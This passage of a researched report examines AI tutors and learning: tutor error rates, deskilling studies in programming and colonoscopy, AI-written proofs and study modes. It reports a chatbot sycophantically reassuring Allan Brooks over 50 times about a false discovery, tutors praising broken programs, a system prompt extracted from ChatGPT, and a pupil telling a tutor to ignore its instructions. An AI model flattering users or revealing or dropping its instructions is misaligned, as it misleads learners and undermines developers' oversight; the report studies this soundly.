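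These rates are not directly comparable, because a conversation contains many replies and so more chances for error. The tutors also had different information. LearnLM received each question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it, so it had little left to work out, whereas the children's tutor had to interpret a shared screen and a child's voice.

The LearnLM figure may also be too low. Human tutors read every draft before a pupil saw it and changed about a quarter. They found the five errors when they later reviewed those changes, so the count could miss errors in drafts they had approved. Still, a very low error rate is plausible for familiar school mathematics with so much supplied in advance.

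A university course is closer to what a newcomer to a science would study. In *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026), a small model tailored to one large mathematics class gave fully correct answers 75.3% of the time and mostly correct answers another 12%. The remaining answers, about one in eight, were not even mostly correct.

In Munich, GPT-4 made mistakes even though it had the lecturer's solutions, mostly when the student had made one first. Herklotz and colleagues counted errors in about 11% of its feedback on wrong answers and 2.6% of its feedback on right answers. Students who answered wrongly, and so most needed a good explanation, were therefore about four times as likely to get faulty feedback. The pattern may persist in newer models, because explaining an unexpected wrong answer is harder than confirming an expected right one.

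The errors were also concentrated, with more than a third coming from two of the exam's 38 tasks. In one, a variable recorded only whether a household had any children, but GPT-4 repeatedly treated it as the number of children. Comparing notes would not help much if several classmates had received the same wrong explanation. Herklotz and colleagues worry most about fluently explained conceptual errors, like the misread variable. Students can more easily spot a mistake such as feedback that rejects 0.30 euros because the solution says 30 cents.

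A tutor may also overlook a learner's mistake without saying anything false. Jacobs and colleagues observed 23 children aged 9 to 13 using a tutor with Scratch, a language for building programs from coloured blocks. The tutor missed the error in 61.5% of the 603 replies it gave when there was one to address. It sometimes praised a program that did not work, or moved on to something else.

The researchers' own tests had not predicted this. Before the lessons, one of them tried the tutor on 24 faulty programs, and it missed the error in only 15.7% of the relevant replies. But the researcher began each conversation by describing what was wrong, which children rarely did. Half of the children's messages had six words or fewer, and most just answered the tutor. The model version also changed between the tests and the lessons, which may explain part of the difference.

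Benchmarks can make AI tutors look even better. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) gave four commercial models written dialogues containing a student's mistake. An automatic scorer judged that the text version of Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the mistake every time, and that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 91.5% of the time. The models located the mistake correctly less often, 72.5% to 78% of the time. These dialogues included the mistake, but a newcomer may not mention the step that went wrong.

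The children's tutor sounded natural in 98% of its replies. A video had warned the children that the tutor could be wrong, yet nine of the 23 said afterwards that they trusted its answers to always be correct. Adults may be more sceptical, but Li's participants were adults with a financial reason to look for errors.

Even a tutor that never fabricates a reference can give wrong answers. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) reports a check of ten requests to a business-school tutor. Every citation led to a real passage in the textbook, but two answers contradicted their source and four missed evidence in the book. The researchers chose the requests to diagnose problems, so these numbers are not an error rate.

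Errors also matter when a tutor writes its own practice problems. In *StudentBench*, students could dispute a tutor's answer to a problem it had written. They did so most often with GPT-5.4 mini, on about 11% of the quantitative problems they answered. Some of those students were surely wrong, so this rate measures disagreement rather than tutor errors. Students tended to raise fewer disputes with tutors whose problems experts preferred.

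The university figure from Liu, Xiao and colleagues implies that someone who had 20 such conversations would encounter about two that contained an error. If that person had a 15% chance of catching each error, as in the statistics experiment, the chance of missing both would be about 72% (0.85 × 0.85). This calculation is only illustrative, because natural errors may be easier or harder to spot than planted ones.

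Better instructions can reduce errors. Liu, Xiao and colleagues added prompts to ten of the chatbots, including one that told the model to base its claims on evidence and check its reasoning. They randomly assigned 200 college students to the original or altered versions. Incorrect content appeared in 10.3% of conversations with the original chatbots and 2.1% of those with the altered ones. The students were paid to play a role, and an AI judge counted the errors, although it had agreed well with human coders. The altered chatbots seemed more likely to give away an answer too early, doing so in 9.8% of conversations compared with 6.0% for the originals. The study did not measure learning.

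### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

The experiments lasted an hour or two at most, but Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025. He began by asking for a simple explanation of the number pi. By the end, he believed that he and ChatGPT had created a new kind of mathematics powerful enough to break the encryption that protects the internet, and he had tried to warn the authorities.

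Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported the story in The New York Times in August 2025, after reading the whole conversation. They found that Brooks had asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times and it had reassured him each time. He stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly false.

Brooks tried to check the idea, but he asked the same model in the same conversation, where everything it had already written supported him. Gemini had no such history. A new conversation with a different model is a better test, particularly if the question doesn't reveal whose idea it is. But models can share the same mistakes, so this test doesn't replace an expert or a calculation.

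One case cannot show how often this happens, and few newcomers will spend 300 hours on a single idea. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later ran some of the company's classifiers on about 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. The classifiers flagged more than 85% of the messages for unwavering agreement. A developer could use such tools to detect a conversation like this while it is happening.

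In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it was too sycophantic. According to Bo and colleagues, OpenAI traced the problem to a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. Brooks's conversation began after the withdrawal, so restoring the earlier version had not solved the problem.

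When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. But a student in Bo's experiment, who compared GPT-5 to a scientist, found GPT-4o friendlier. If developers train models on what users like, they may reward the agreement that keeps beginners from learning.

Later models still give in to some kinds of pressure. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in short conversations, using 360 common misconceptions in six subjects, from physics to economics. After the tutor had a chance to correct the misconception, the simulated student pushed back by saying that their notes agreed with them, asking not to be told they were wrong, or defending the mistake with advanced terminology that did not apply.

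GPT-5.2 resisted the terminology better than it resisted appeals to notes or feelings, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave in to the terminology. Kasneci and Kasneci caution that two models and scripted conversations cannot show how common the problem is among tutors in general. The problem is also hard to score, because kindly correcting a student can look much like kindly agreeing with a mistake. Some deference is reasonable, for example when a student's notes use a different notation from the model's.

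Newcomers who are experts in another field are at particular risk of misapplying its terminology. A physicist who misunderstands how a population of cells reaches equilibrium can defend the mistake fluently in thermodynamic terms. A tutor that agrees because the terms sound expert will then use them to justify the mistake.

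## AI that does the reasoning: programmers, endoscopists and theorists

Even an AI that makes no mistakes can hold learners back if it does the work that would have taught them. In the clearest experiment on this, programmers had to learn a new tool. Experts who let an AI do part of their reasoning run a different risk, which researchers have studied in doctors and which theoretical computer scientists began to confront in 2026.

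### Programmers learn a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers on Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing asynchronous programs in Python. Such programs do other work while they wait for something slow, such as a download. All the participants used Python at least once a week, and none had used Trio before. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had at least seven years of coding experience, so they were newcomers to Trio more than to programming.

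Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and the other was to retrieve records and handle missing ones. The instructions briefly explained the ideas needed, and everyone could search the web. A randomly chosen half of them also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as they could and said that a quiz would follow.

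Everyone took the quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, a difference of 0.74 SD (p = 0.01). The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 of 27 points, or about 15 percentage points, so the 17-point gap between the rounded averages is slightly too large. With only 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The group that had not used the assistant did better at every level of experience.

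People with the AI assistant were about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.39). The time limit may hide part of the difference, because four people without AI did not finish the second task, while everyone with AI did. Some people spent a total of up to 11 minutes using the assistant, mostly working out what to ask.

Both groups spent about as long on the tasks, so time doesn't explain the gap in scores here as it probably does for most of the gap in the Brazilian trial, where students with ChatGPT studied for much less time. But the groups spent their time differently. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. The quiz results suggest that this mattered, because the gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding and explaining errors in code.

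Fixing some of those errors teaches the subject. In Python, calling an asynchronous function creates an object that runs only when the program "awaits" it. A beginner who leaves out "await" gets a warning and a program that does nothing. To fix it, they have to learn the difference between a function and the object it creates, which is one of the ideas the quiz covered. Someone whose assistant wrote the line correctly never sees the warning. Shen and Tamkin infer that participants built the skill by solving such problems on their own, though they did not vary the number of errors to test this.

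The result seems to conflict with the one at Middlebury, where students with ChatGPT learned slightly more, including those who had it write their essays. But the Middlebury students had to stay for most of an hour and had a text to study, while the programmers earned a flat $150 and were told to hurry. An assistant also takes away more of the learning when it writes code, because people mostly learn a software library by using it, whereas a student can learn about carbon capture by reading.

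The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so it does not show whether the gap would last. A programmer who needed Trio for a job would meet the same ideas again and might catch up. The participants with AI at least seemed to notice what they had missed. They rated their own learning lower than the others did, and some wrote afterwards that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding.

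### Asking for code and asking for explanations

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the participants and sorted 24 of the 26 who had the assistant into six patterns of use.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
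| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or repair their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, and the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, as they did at Middlebury, and those who were lost had more reason to ask for the code. The gap may therefore partly reflect who was struggling anyway. The people who kept asking for repairs were the slowest as well as the lowest scorers, which fits this explanation. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison does not show cause and effect, so it cannot establish that anyone who asks for explanations will learn as much with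 AI as without it.

Selection could explain much of the difference between usage patterns. Quiz scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. If they followed a bell curve, the better half of the group without AI would have averaged about 84% and the weaker half about 50%. The two halves of the AI group scored 69% and 33%, each about 15 points lower. The results would look much the same if the assistant had lowered everyone's score by a similar amount and the usage patterns had merely separated strong programmers from weak ones. That is an extreme assumption, and how people used the assistant probably did matter. But those who asked only conceptual questions may still have learned less than they would have without it.

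Within the AI group, people who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it, which suggests that retyping is not a remedy. It took longer but evidently did not make them think harder about what the code did.

The assistant was also limited by the standards of late 2026. Its users had to write a question, move the answer into their own file, run it and deal with any error. A coding agent needs only a single instruction and does the rest. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because writing a question makes people think about the task, and agents need fewer questions. In their trial, the people who worked most like an agent's users had the assistant write everything, and they scored 39%. If everyone with AI had scored the same, the gap would have been about 28 points instead of 17, but this estimate is based on four people who chose to work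 that way.

An agent could also change what there is to learn. Programmers who direct agents write little code themselves and spend more time deciding how the parts of a program should fit together, a skill that neither the tasks nor the quiz covered. They may also finish several projects in the time one used to take. Whether they learn from those projects would depend partly on whether they study what the agent did. They might not, since the Brazilian students mostly chose to save time when they had a similar chance.

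### Endoscopists after AI arrives

The best-known study of deskilling, the loss of a skill that people already have, is about colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large intestine to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced a program that marks suspected growths on the screen, which they switched on for some days and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the program in the three months before its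 introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The program has little in common with an AI tutor. It marks places in an image without providing explanations or questions, and it is not a language model. The study is relevant to newcomers only because it shows what may happen to a person's own judgment when a computer does part of the work.

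The study by Budzyń and colleagues also compares two periods and includes no centres that went without AI throughout. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling and called the study an early signal. The review lists changes over time, differences between patients and the season as other possible explanations. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male, but after adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI arrived.

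A heavier workload could also explain the drop. The same doctors performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, 648 without AI and 734 with it. That is a 74% increase, even though the analysis left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after AI arrived. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the data the paper lists do not include how long they looked. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop.

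Budzyń and colleagues told The Hospitalist they were surprised that detection rates fell more at centres that started with higher rates, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. But a centre that has an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, with or without AI. This could explain why rates fell more at some centres than others, but not why the overall rate fell.

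If AI did cause the drop, it did so within about three months, during which the doctors used it in roughly half of their examinations. People seldom lose a fifth of a skill they have practised for decades that quickly, so a change in attention seems more likely than a loss of ability. Doctors used to a screen that flags growths may have searched less actively when it was off. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after), so the missed growths may have been mostly minor. But advanced adenomas are rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate decline.

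A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies. The table shows the share of colonoscopies that found at least one polyp (a growth) of 5 mm or more.

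| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. They seem to have kept about half of the gain afterwards, but the group's average rose partly because three of the seven doctors, all with below-average rates at the start, did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in that phase were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03). This ratio is not adjusted for differences between patients, who were older in the last phase and less often had inflammatory bowel disease. Doctors found polyps more often in such patients, so there could have been a small loss despite the ratio. For the experienced doctors, the ratio was 0.93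 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that range.

Both studies may still be right, because they counted different things. The Polish figure includes adenomas of any size, so if the doctors there mainly missed small ones, the Norwegian measure would not have detected a similar loss. The Norwegian trial also had no group that worked without AI throughout. This matters most for the inexperienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when they joined. One might expect them to improve through practice over the months of the trial. Their flat result could mean that AI made no difference, or that it held back their improvement.

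A smaller study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found that doctors who had trained with detection AI later did better colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. The AI's marks on the screen could plausibly teach trainees by immediately showing them what they have just overlooked. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference.

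### Theorists and proofs they did not devise

Theoretical computer scientists prove theorems about what computers can do and how quickly. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had understood almost none of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who is married to Aaronson and had worked on the conjecture for years, found its proof impossible to read without help from an AI. She asked OpenAI's Astra what one part of the construction achieved, and it assembled the answer from claims scattered through the paper.

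A newcomer can now use AI to write a paper proving a theorem in a field they have never studied. *Explaining the New Policies*, from the committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, gives this as the reason for the conference's new rules in 2027. It argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone cares about it. The committee worried about the number of papers, their quality, and speakers who couldn't answer basic questions on their own work. It had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600, but STOC's public list shows 1,665.

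Authors may submit at most five papers, under their own names, and the papers are public from the start. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk, which should reflect the authors' own understanding. The committee describes the paper as the main thing under review, but the instructions allow reviewers to reject it for a poor talk alone.

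The video is a weak test of competence because authors can prepare it with unlimited AI help. Someone who has rehearsed a clear 25-minute script may still be unable to answer the first question from the audience, which was one of the committee's worries. Only one author has to appear, so the others may understand much less. The videos also total about 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members if each video had one viewer, and reviewers do not have to watch them. The requirement may do more good by discouraging people who know they could not give the talk. The committee calls its rules experiments, and it will not announce its decisions on the papers until February 2027.

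Universities face a similar problem when they hire. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, November 2026) endorses a statement by a group of theory faculty on how to choose among candidates. The statement asks departments to consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones, and to test more thoroughly how well candidates understand them. Departments could do this in interviews with more mathematics or in a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the work at a blackboard. Listeners can interrupt in either format, which they can't do with a video.

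Fortnow doubts that departments can find out in other ways what a candidate contributed. Authors will word their disclosures of AI use carefully once committees use them to judge people, and many recommendation letters now seem to be written by AI. Fortnow suggests that an AI interviewer could check whether candidates understand their own research, but expects departments to be uneasy about it.

Part of the proposal predates the problem. Huiberts points out in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European employers and funders already judge applicants on a few chosen papers. This limits the reward for producing many papers but does not show whether applicants understand the three they submit. Huiberts also reports that junior researchers worry about how committees will value work if they know the applicant did not come up with the proofs.

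These documents record what experienced people in the field fear and expect. None of them measures how well authors understand their papers or whether theorists have lost any skill. Submissions have risen, but they would also rise if experts used AI to work faster.

### Which skills are still worth having

Losing a skill matters little if nobody needs it any more. Shen and Tamkin accept part of this argument. They left questions about writing code out of their quiz, partly because AI or a web search can easily correct syntax, and Anthropic expects such details to matter less than a program's overall design. In mathematics, 32 researchers who met at Harvard in October 2026 concluded that being the first to prove a result should count for less, especially where AI can find the argument with little work. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) favors giving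 more credit for good questions and clear exposition, including for turning a verified AI proof into something people can read.

The colonoscopy figures can also support letting a skill decline. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Adding that to the lower unaided rate of 22.4% would give 30.5%, slightly more than the 28.4% the doctors had achieved alone. On these numbers, patients would be better off if the AI was always on, but worse off whenever it was off. The calculation is rough because it combines different doctors and programs.

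The usual reply is that people still need skill to check the AI's work. This objection is serious for programmers, because the assistant's users did worst on debugging, the skill they would need most when an AI's code fails. But someone who checks poorly can also make the results worse. In the computer-based biology tests described earlier, novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and on some tests the models did better alone.

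The skill needed to check an AI's work depends on what else can catch its errors. For many AI proofs, a program called Lean checks every step, so no human has to follow the argument to know that it holds. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, notes that somebody must still check that the theorem in Lean is the one people meant to prove. That requires knowing the definitions, but it takes far less knowledge than finding the proof. Programmers have tests, which catch only the failures that someone thought to test for. Doctors have the least help, because if neither the doctor nor the AI notices a growth, nothing shows at the time that they missed it.

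The disagreement then depends on whether people can learn to check work they have never learned to do. Shen and Tamkin's explanation of the debugging gap suggests that this is hard, because programmers learn to find errors by making them. Yet the highest scores in the AI group came from the two people who had the assistant write their code and then questioned it until they understood. Two people are too few to settle the question, but they show that someone can learn by studying a finished solution closely.

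The mathematicians at Harvard had another reason to keep the skill. They think authors should understand their papers in detail and cannot hand this responsibility to Lean or an AI reviewer, because the purpose of mathematics is human understanding and not only collecting true statements. They also want to preserve ways to contribute without AI. Many people take up a new science because they want to understand it, so this reasoning is relevant to them, though it would not persuade a company that just needs working software.

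Knowing what to ask an AI about its work can take years of study. Moshkovitz complained that the Unique Games paper relied on earlier techniques without discussing why known impossibility results did not rule them out. Her complaint identified the part that most needed explaining, though the theorem was not in doubt because Lean had already checked the proof. A newcomer who had never heard of those impossibility results would not have known that anything was missing.

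## Tutors instructed to hold back the answer

The assistant in Shen and Tamkin's trial wrote whole solutions on request, and its users learned less. Developers can instead instruct a model to hold back the answer so that the learner does the work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer a version of this, but trials have had mixed results.

### Turning a general model into a tutor

A general-purpose model usually answers the question it gets. The easiest way to make it teach is a system instruction, which is text the developer places before every conversation. The developer might instruct the model to ask what the learner has tried, give one hint at a time and withhold the answer until the learner has made an attempt.

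An instruction to give hints doesn't include the right answer, so developers can also give the model the solutions, as Kestin did for the Harvard physics tutor.

Google trained a model, LearnLM, to tutor. According to *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026), LearnLM's developers treat teaching as a form of following instructions. They added examples of teaching to the last stage of training so that a teacher or developer can specify how the tutor should behave. Another system, KELE, uses one agent to plan the next teaching step and another to write the reply.

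A developer can also limit when the model is available. In the Berlin trial by Fischer and colleagues, making students read for ten minutes before using the model had no clear benefit. Walker and colleagues describe a Spanish trial in which an algorithm decided when 105 university students could open a chatbot during reading tasks. These students scored higher than those with unrestricted access, but not significantly higher than those with no chatbot.

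### Study modes and how to leave them

OpenAI launched study mode for ChatGPT on July 29, 2025. A user selects "Study and learn" from the tools menu and asks a question, and ChatGPT replies with guiding questions suited to the user's goal and level. Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it wanted students to "learn something — not just finish something".

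At its launch, study mode was a set of system instructions that OpenAI wrote with teachers and scientists for the ordinary model. Willison (2025), a programmer who got ChatGPT to reveal what appears to be the full text, quotes the company's list of aims, which include encouraging active participation and limiting how much a learner has to take in at once. OpenAI explains in *Introducing study mode* that using instructions let it learn quickly from students' feedback but also led to some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes. It planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models later.

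Anthropic's learning mode for Claude and Google's Guided Learning for Gemini work similarly. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) describes all three as emphasising guiding questions and support for the learner's own reasoning.

Users can turn study mode off at any time, as The Decoder notes. They can also paste the same question into an ordinary chat. BGR makes the same point in its headline, *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating*. Study modes are therefore most useful to people who already want the model to withhold the answer.

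Walker and colleagues list two randomized trials of these modes. In a trial of 90 high-school students in Taiwan, those who used ChatGPT's study mode for inquiry activities did better on argumentation and critical thinking than those who had feedback from classmates or no extra help. In Sierra Leone, teachers used Guided Learning in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Scores among the 1,423 pupils in the trial were 0.26 SD higher with Guided Learning than with standard teaching, and stronger pupils gained more.

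Neither trial had a group that used the same model without the teaching mode, so neither shows that holding back the answer produced the gain. In Sierra Leone, the pupils also worked in pairs towards goals their teachers had set. Google helped run that trial.

The companies' general rules for their models also cover dependence. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can supply it. The constitution treats the case differently if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities.

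The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, includes an example in which a developer has set up the model as an algebra tutor that gives hints but not full answers. When a pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the model is supposed to keep to the developer's instructions and work through the problem with the pupil. A school can therefore set a rule that its pupils can't cancel with a message. An adult using ChatGPT or Claude alone has nobody to set that rule and has to ask the model to hold back answers.

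### Practice with GPT-4 in Turkish high schools

The best-known test of holding back the answer is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani and colleagues (2025). In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 Turkish pupils in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute maths sessions, each on a different topic. In each session, a teacher reviewed the topic, and the pupils practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints, or with only their textbook and notes. They then took a test without AI. The researchers randomly assigned whole classrooms, so the results are less precise than if they had assigned the same number of pupils individually.

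| Practised with | Problems solved in practice | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher than without AI | 17% lower than without AI |
| Hint-giving tutor | 127% higher than without AI | About the same as without AI |

These percentages are relative to the group without AI. For every 10 practice problems that group solved, pupils with the chatbot solved about 15 and those with the tutor about 23.

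Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often just asked for the answer, which suggests that they missed the practice that would have taught them the method. But their chatbot also solved the problems correctly only about half the time, according to The Hechinger Report. Its method was wrong in 42% of cases and its arithmetic in 8%. The hint-giving tutor made few such errors because the researchers had given it the correct solutions.

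The two versions therefore differed in accuracy as well as in whether they gave answers. Some pupils may have done badly on the test because they had carefully studied a wrong method. No group had a chatbot that gave full and correct solutions, so the trial could not separate the effect of wrong solutions from the effect of being given answers. Current models rarely fail at high-school mathematics, so wrong solutions would probably do much less harm today. Copying would be more tempting, though, because the answers would be right.

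Pupils using the tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as pupils without AI but learned no more, which shows how far assisted performance can differ from competence. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, suggest that pupils may have lost interest once they realised that the tutor would not give them answers, but that is hard to reconcile with how many problems they solved. The hints may instead have contained so much of the reasoning that pupils had only the last step to finish.

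Pupils with the chatbot did not think it had made them learn less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done on the test. Knowledge at Wharton reports that even high achievers were too optimistic.

### Answers at once or hints first

A newer trial seems to contradict the one in Turkey. In *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) taught 199 American college students the multimedia principle, the finding that people learn better from words and pictures together than from words alone. The students, whose average age was about 32, worked through 13 tasks and got feedback from GPT-5, which drew on a lecturer's slides.

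All the students had to attempt a task before getting feedback. Half, chosen at random, then immediately saw the correct answer with an explanation. The others got encouragement and a hint, and saw the explained answer only if they failed again.

After adjusting for starting scores, students who saw the answer at once averaged 11.2 out of 20 on the final test, compared with 10.4 for students who got hints first. The difference is about 0.33 SD (p = 0.02). The students who got hints first felt more encouraged and more independent, and reported more mental effort. Both groups spent about half an hour on the tasks.

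Cao and colleagues examined whether the students' feelings and behavior could explain the 0.83-point loss. Students who felt encouraged tended to score higher, and those who needed three or more submissions on a task tended to score lower. In their model, these two influences almost cancel out (+0.22 and −0.19 points), so together they explain almost none of the loss. Struggling students would also have needed more submissions under any kind of feedback.

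The amount of explanation each group received may matter more. Students who saw answers at once got an explanation on all 13 tasks, even when they were right. Students in the hint group got praise and advice when they succeeded, but saw the explained answer only after failing a task twice. They made 21.3 submissions on average, which is 8.3 more than one per task if they attempted every task. At least 4.2 of these extra submissions came from the 2.1 tasks, on average, where they submitted three or more times, which leaves at most 4.1 tasks with exactly two submissions. The hint group therefore saw the explained answer on at most about 6 of the 13 tasks.

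If that is the reason, the trial is stronger evidence that explanations help learners than that delaying the answer hurts them. A tutor could give hints first and still explain the answer at the end of every task.

The two trials also differed in ways that could explain their apparent conflict.

| | Bastani and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| Before getting an answer | Pupils could ask straight away | Students had to make an attempt |
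| Accuracy of direct answers | About half were correct | Based on the lecturer's slides |
| Hints compared with | Direct answers and no AI | Direct answers only |
| Skill | Solving mathematics problems | Understanding and recognising a principle |
| Final test | New test on the topic | Same questions as before the tasks |

Requiring an attempt seems the most important of these. A Turkish pupil could ask for a solution before thinking about the problem, but Cao's students had already committed to an answer, so an explanation could show them where they had gone wrong. Accuracy probably mattered too. The kind of skill may also have mattered, since a good explanation can teach a principle, but solving equations takes practice.

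Walker and colleagues suggest another difference: the Turkish tutor's hints came from teachers, whereas GPT-5 wrote its own. They also describe a German trial in which 241 pupils learned no more from a chatbot with added prompts about motivation and study strategies than from standard ChatGPT. Those prompts did not change the explanations of physics and English, so the quality of the help may be what counts.

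These differences don't make the results incompatible. In Turkey, students given direct answers did worse than those who practised alone. Cao and colleagues had no group without AI, so they can't say whether either kind of feedback was better than a textbook.

### Questions after each mistake

A tutor can also hold back the answer by asking smaller questions until the learner finds it, which researchers call Socratic tutoring. Asher, Cao and Carvalho tested this in *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) with 400 American adults who could not turn a word problem about fencing into an equation, after screening out 470 people who could.

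One practice problem concerned a rectangular yard with sides x and y, enclosed by 500 feet of fencing except for a 10-foot gate in one side. One participant wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor, which ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant answered 2x + 2y. The tutor then asked how the gate changed the total. The participant removed a whole side again, so the tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only part of it. That question led to the correct equation, 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

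Everyone worked on three such problems, with one of four kinds of feedback chosen at random. They then solved harder versions alone.

| Feedback after each attempt | Score on the harder versions | Time on practice |
|---|---|---|
| The correct equation | 41% | 6.8 min |
| The equation and a standard explanation | 48% | 6.8 min |
| The same, plus an explanation of the person's own error | 42% | 7.3 min |
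| Socratic questions | 54% | 13.3 min |

The Socratic group scored 0.24 SD above the two groups given explanations (p = 0.048). Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit, so they had little reason to look for one. They had also expected the extra time to feel like a burden, but the Socratic group found the session less frustrating and more interesting than the groups given explanations did.

This benefit is uncertain, however. Part of the gap arises because people who read about their own error scored low. Socratic questions added about 6 points over the standard explanation alone, which could easily be due to chance with about 100 people in each group. The groups did equally well on a problem that combined several ideas. Socratic practice also took nearly twice as long, and nobody tested whether the other groups would have caught up if they had spent the extra time on more problems.

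Asher and colleagues, like Cao and colleagues, made people attempt a problem first, but the two groups reached opposite conclusions about holding back the answer. One likely reason is that Asher's tutor was meant to end every conversation with the correct equation and a short explanation, even for people who had been right at once. It asked up to six questions before that, whereas Cao's tutor gave a single hint and often no explanation afterwards.

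Pupils have less reason to answer a tutor's questions if they can move on after a mistake. In March 2026, Oreopoulos and colleagues ran a trial with more than 6,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. All the pupils used a practice website called NUMI for one mathematics lesson. A random half also had an AI tutor that walked them through each mistake without simply giving the answer, while the others saw a worked solution. Separately, a random half of the pupils had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. Everyone took a short test a week later.

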